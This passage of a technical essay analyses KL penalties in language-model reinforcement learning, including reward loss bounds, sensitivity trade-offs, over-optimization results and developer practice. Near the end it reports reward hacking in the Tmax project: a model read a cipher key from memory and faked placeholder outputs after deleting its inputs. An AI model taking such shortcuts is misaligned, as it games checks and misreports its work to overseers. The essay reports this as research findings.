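An exact formula is also available. Any policy's objective falls short of the optimum by β times the policy's divergence from π\*. Applying this to the best policy gives

lost reward = β × (D − KL(π\* ‖ π₀) − KL(best policy ‖ π\*)).

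*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses the same identity for problems with several steps.

The proof works with any policy in place of the best one, and a slightly worse policy often gives a tighter limit on the loss. Suppose D is 10, but 5 percent of the reference's answers score within 0.05 of the maximum. A policy that gives only those answers has a divergence of 3.0, so π\* loses at most 0.05 + 3.0β. This limit keeps the loss within 0.1 for β up to 0.0167, compared with 0.01 under the original limit.

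The loss also has an upper bound that does not depend on β. The average reward of π\* is at least that of the reference, so the loss is at most the gap between the maximum reward and the reference's average.

### A product that β cannot change

The policy's sensitivity is at most 1/(2β), and its loss is at most βD. Multiplying the two limits gives

(1/(2β)) × βD = D/2.

Halving β halves the bound on the loss and doubles the bound on the sensitivity. The developer can choose between the two by setting β, but only a reference policy closer to the best policy improves the trade-off.

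Suppose the developer can accept a loss of 0.1. If D is 10, β can be 0.01, and the sensitivity is then at most 50. A refit that changes no score by more than 0.002 therefore moves the policy by at most 0.10 in total variation distance.

An entropy bonus makes the uniform policy the reference. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one answer is best, D is 1,000 × ln(100,000), or about 11,500. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 then requires β below 0.000009, which raises the limit on sensitivity to about 57,600. To keep the shift within 0.10, a refit could change scores by no more than 0.0000017. Even a billion answers tied for best would reduce D by only 21. The bias term in Shen's theorem on entropy bonuses is also βD.

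Both factors are upper limits, so their product overstates the cost for many rewards, though it is not always far off. Suppose one answer has D = 10 and leads all the others by 10β. The penalized optimum gives that answer half the time and loses 5β on average. Sensitivity is at its maximum of 1/(2β) at an even split, so the actual product is 2.5, half the limit. If the answer leads by 20β instead, the optimum gives it nearly always, and both the loss and the local sensitivity are close to zero.

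The limits also bound the loss from making β large enough to guarantee convergence. The refit loop is guaranteed to converge if β is above K/2, where K is the most points a score can move when the policy changes completely. At that threshold, the loss is at most KD/2. To keep this bound within 0.1, K can be at most 0.02 when D is 10, and at most 0.000017 with the entropy bonus above.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

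Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the exact loss in this case. Let q be the share of correct answers under the reference and z the share under the new policy. The penalized optimum satisfies

ln(z/(1 − z)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β.

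The penalty thus lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/β). If the reference is right 25 percent of the time, the optimum is right 71 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.99 percent at β = 0.1. If the reference is right once in a million tries, the optimum is right only 2 percent of the time at β = 0.1 but 99.8 percent at β = 0.05.

The table compares the sensitivity a developer must accept to keep the loss within 0.1, first for arbitrary rewards and then for right-or-wrong rewards.

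| Reference policy | D | Sensitivity limit, any rewards | Sensitivity limit, right-or-wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 25% of the time | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Right once in 22,000 tries | 10 | 50 | 6.1 |
| Uniform over 1,000-token strings, one of them right | 11,500 | 57,600 | 5,760 |

A KL penalty loses less reward when answers are graded only right or wrong, because every wrong answer scores a full point below a right one. In the worst case for the general limit, many answers fall short by less than that, so the penalized policy keeps more probability on them. The loss still grows with D even when grading is right or wrong. A KL penalty therefore loses little reward when reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successes more frequent, but a lot when the model must find something it almost never does.

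The direction of the penalty also matters. The same paper considers the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which the common k3 loss applies when the policy makes a single choice. With a small β, the share of wrong answers at the optimum is about β(1 − q), so it falls only in proportion to β. If the reference is right 25 percent of the time (q = 0.25) and β is 0.1, the reversed penalty leaves 7.3 percent of answers wrong, compared with 0.014 percent under the intended penalty. The reversed penalty also allows a much larger sensitivity to reward, so it can be worse for both accuracy and smoothness.

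The paper's proof splits the KL divergence into the change in the share of correct answers and the changes in proportion within the correct and wrong groups. Only penalizing the change in share reduces accuracy, because the optimum can leave the proportions within each group unchanged. Penalizing only the changes within groups would therefore not reduce accuracy, but it would not restrain a shift between the groups either, so the policy would again jump if a refit changed which group scored higher.

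### Could another rule do better?

The KL penalty leads to one rule for turning scores into probabilities. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, asked whether any other rule could be smoother for the same loss. They studied rules that choose among N options with an average score within τ of the maximum, whatever the scores are.

Some sensitivity is unavoidable even with two options. Suppose τ is 0.1. If either option leads by 0.4, the rule can choose the other at most 25 percent of the time. Swapping the two scores changes each by 0.4 and must move at least half of the probability from one option to the other, so the rule's sensitivity must be at least 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

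For N options, the exponential rule, which is the softmax, meets the requirement with β = τ/ln N. The logarithm of any option's probability then changes by at most 2 ln N/τ per point of reward. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule can do much better if the change in the policy is a KL or Rényi divergence. The constant is always more than

(ln N − 2)/(4τ).

The proof starts with all scores equal. We can assume that the rule then chooses uniformly, because averaging it over all relabelings of the options makes it neither less smooth nor less accurate. We then raise one option's score by 2τ. To lose no more than τ, the rule must choose that option at least half the time. The KL divergence of such a policy from the uniform one is at least (1/2) ln N − 1. Dividing this bound by the change in score, 2τ, gives the result.

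The argument also applies to rules that return a reference policy when all scores are equal. If an answer has reference probability q and leads by 2τ, its probability must rise to at least one half, so the KL divergence is at least (1/2) ln(1/q) − 0.69. Here ln(1/q), which is D for that answer, replaces ln N. The distance from the reference to the best answer therefore limits any such rule, not just the exponential one.

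#### The piecewise linear rule

Epasto and colleagues construct a rule that does better under a different measure of change. Its probabilities are linear functions of the scores as long as the order of the scores and the set of options within τ of the best stay the same. Options more than τ below the best get zero probability. With two options, penalizing squared probabilities with β = τ gives the same rule, but with more options the two rules differ.

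Its advantage appears when there are many options. Suppose N options start with equal scores and one score rises by g. Under the piecewise linear rule, that option's probability grows steadily to 1 as g approaches τ, at a rate of about 1/τ for any N. Under the exponential rule, its probability stays near zero until g is close to τ, then climbs at a rate of up to ln N/(4τ). With a million options, that maximum rate is about 3.5 times the rate under the piecewise linear rule.

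If the reward change is measured as the sum of the changes in all scores, the piecewise linear rule's sensitivity in total variation distance is at most 2/τ, while the exponential rule's is at least ln N/(4τ).

However, a refit can change many scores at once, so the refit loop needs a bound in terms of the largest change in any score. Epasto and colleagues prove that, under this measure, every rule's sensitivity is at least a constant multiple of ln N/τ. The exponential rule matches this lower bound up to a constant factor, so the piecewise linear rule can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

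It also has practical drawbacks. It gives some options zero probability, so a small refit can make a previously impossible answer possible, and log-probabilities can change by any amount. It treats all options alike instead of favoring those that a reference policy prefers. With τ = 0.1 on the reward model that Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings, it would choose only their best string and any others that scored nearly as high or higher. A KL penalty can keep the probability of such a string low because the reference almost never produces it.

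This is also how a KL penalty avoids the factor of ln N, which is about 11,500 for 1,000-token answers. The theorem covers rules that must perform well for every possible set of scores. A rule with a good reference has a small loss only if the reference gives the best answers reasonably often, and it can perform badly otherwise.

#### Rules that ignore the scale of rewards

A developer might prefer to limit the loss to a fixed percentage of the best reward, so that the units do not matter. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with finite sensitivity can do this. If A scores 0.001 and B scores 0, losing at most 10 percent requires choosing A at least 90 percent of the time, and if the scores are swapped, it requires choosing B at least 90 percent of the time. The same is true if the higher score is only a millionth, so the rule must shift at least 80 percent of the probability in response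 to an arbitrarily small change in reward.

*Best-of-n sampling* is also sensitive to small changes in reward. The developer samples n answers from the policy, without training it further, and returns the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that this method needs much less KL divergence than reinforcement learning to achieve a given improvement. Its divergence is only ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 for 60,000 samples. But the choice of answer depends only on the order of the scores. If two styles are equally common and n = 2, the higher-scoring style appears 75 percent of the time, and an arbitrarily small change in reward can reverse the order and reduce that style's share to 25 percent.

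### Bias in mean-field games

The trade-off also appears in mean-field games, where a large population takes the place of the raters and the reward model in the loop. A strong entropy bonus or KL penalty makes the usual method of finding an equilibrium converge, but to a different equilibrium from that of the unregularized game. According to Akbaş and colleagues, Yardim and colleagues observed that convergence guarantees need heavy regularization, which biases the result. They also proved that without special structure, even approximate equilibria are hard to compute, so developers cannot expect an efficient general method that avoids the bias.

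In the left-right game of Cui and Koeppl, for example, crowding is penalized twice as heavily on the right as on the left, so at equilibrium two thirds of the agents go left. With an entropy bonus of β = 1, which is strong enough for the loop to converge, the stable share is only 57 percent. A single agent could then gain about 0.12 by always going left, much less than the loss bound of 0.69. The bound has that value because always going left has a KL divergence of ln 2 from the uniform policy.

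Whether any β gives both convergence and a good approximation depends on the game and the reference policy. Cui and Koeppl often found such a β by experiment, but as β grows the policy approaches the reference, so the reference sets a minimum standard for the result. A better reference therefore reduces the loss from a strong penalty, as the loss bound also implies.

Games with more steps can be harder for two reasons. Akbaş and colleagues note that, for KL penalties in fixed-length games, the available guarantee requires a stronger penalty as the number of steps grows. D often grows too, because it sums the best policy's departure from the reference at each step.

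### Lost reward and lost quality

The loss bound applies to learned reward, which is not the same as quality. If the policy would have earned the extra reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, losing that reward does no harm.

Gao and colleagues measured the difference in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters and supplied the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, it followed

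gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

for reinforcement learning. This formula has its peak where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues then varied the strength of a KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold reward. The higher learned reward is expected, because the penalized optimum has the highest learned reward of any policy with the same or lower divergence. They liken the penalty's effect on gold reward to that of stopping training early, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

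This finding gives developers little reason to use a KL penalty for quality alone. It also suggests that a developer who would have stopped early anyway could use the penalty to get a smoother response with no loss of gold reward at the same divergence, provided that training gets close enough to the penalized optimum for the bound to apply.

Later work extends the pattern to *direct alignment* algorithms, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates and found that the formula of Gao and colleagues fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Policies with a smaller KL budget also relied more heavily on simple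 features such as length. A tight limit on divergence can therefore lead a policy to raise its reward in the simplest ways instead of the best ones.

Even a very weak KL penalty can prevent collapse. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that this may be specific to its task, spatial reasoning from video. At that β, the smoothness bound allows a sensitivity of 5,000, so it is unlikely to explain the benefit.

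One possible reason is that even a tiny penalty changes which policy is optimal. With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, every policy that is always correct is equally good, including those that have lost other abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective at β = 0 does not refer to the original model, which allows such forgetting. As β approaches zero from above, the optimum approaches the always-correct policy closest to the original model. At exactly zero, the objective does not select among the always-correct policies, although training on the policy's own answers tends to favor those near the original model.

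### What developers choose

Recent training recipes increasingly set the KL penalty strength β to zero. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the open-weight model of that name, describes removing the KL term from the algorithm used for its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The formula for that stage still contains a β, set to 2, but here it is a threshold for discarding samples on which the training and sampling software disagree too much. The objective for training the model as an agent has no KL penalty either.

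GLM-5's final training stage again pulls the model toward earlier policies. To recover skills that later training had weakened, the developers use the finished models from earlier stages as teachers and train the new model to match their probabilities on its own answers. With enough training, the new model would copy its teacher on each prompt, including any sharp reaction to a reward, so this stage does not replace a penalty during reinforcement learning.

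*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. According to Lambert, its recipe, like those of the earlier models in the series since K2, has no KL penalty or reference policy.

The clearest account of the trade-off comes from a smaller project, *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to complete tasks through a computer's command line. Lambert, a coauthor, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. The paper lists this setting but gives no figures for the comparison, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

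Ivison and colleagues, whose runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, stabilized training in other ways. They used a trust region based on the policy that had generated the samples, computed the model's final layer at higher precision and sampled more answers per task. They also made the simulated computers more reliable, which they found could by itself turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000. These measures address instability within a run, whereas the smoothness bound concerns how the result of a run changes with the reward.

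Some developers still use a KL penalty. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the open-source training software that the Tmax project extended, uses a fixed β of 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a KL penalty as typical of training on a learned reward model, because without one the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

### Competition or less need

These choices may mean that competition pushes developers to give up the guarantee where they need it most. A penalty immediately lowers the reward a policy earns, while a less sensitive policy helps only when the reward function changes. The published reasons fit this explanation. The GLM-5 developers wanted faster improvement, and the Tmax researchers accepted more severe collapses in exchange for higher reward.

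GLM-5 also has a general training stage that uses learned reward models, fixed rules, and language models that judge answers. Its developers acknowledge that some of these reward models are more susceptible to reward hacking. A smooth response would be most useful in a stage like this, but their description doesn't mention a KL penalty or give the training objective, so it isn't clear evidence that they dropped the penalty there too.

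Alternatively, developers may drop the penalty because they need it less. Lambert argues that *verifiable rewards*, which come from checking an answer instead of predicting people's preferences, are much less prone to over-optimization. If the checker never changes, there is also no refit loop, so K is zero and any β satisfies the convergence condition. This explanation fits GLM-5, whose reasoning stage used right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, science and programming. It would also explain why recipes with verifiable rewards often omit the penalty, while training on learned reward models typically keeps it.

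Results from Tmax also suggest that removing the penalty need not damage other abilities. Its 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5 to 29.6 percent on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. With command-line access, it also improved from 72 to 93 percent on AIME mathematics competition problems, which were not part of its training.

But verifiable rewards can be wrong, and developers do change them. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their original 14,601 tasks. It classified 76 percent as having checks too weak to show that the work was complete, another 11 percent as revealing the answer, and only 8 percent as having no problems. They repaired most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. A model trained on the repaired tasks scored 65.6 percent on an easier version of the benchmark, compared with 59.8 percent for one trained before the repairs.

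Some cheating remained. In one test, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. In another, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. The benchmark's checks caught both attempts, which scored zero, but they show that a model trained on repaired tasks may still look for shortcuts.

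Repairing a checker is a kind of refit. If developers repair it because a policy has found a shortcut, the reward depends on the policy's behavior and K is no longer zero. The repair can also change rewards by a large amount, since an answer that used to pass may now fail, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0. Reinstating the KL penalty would not by itself guarantee a small response to such changes, because a typical β is far too low.
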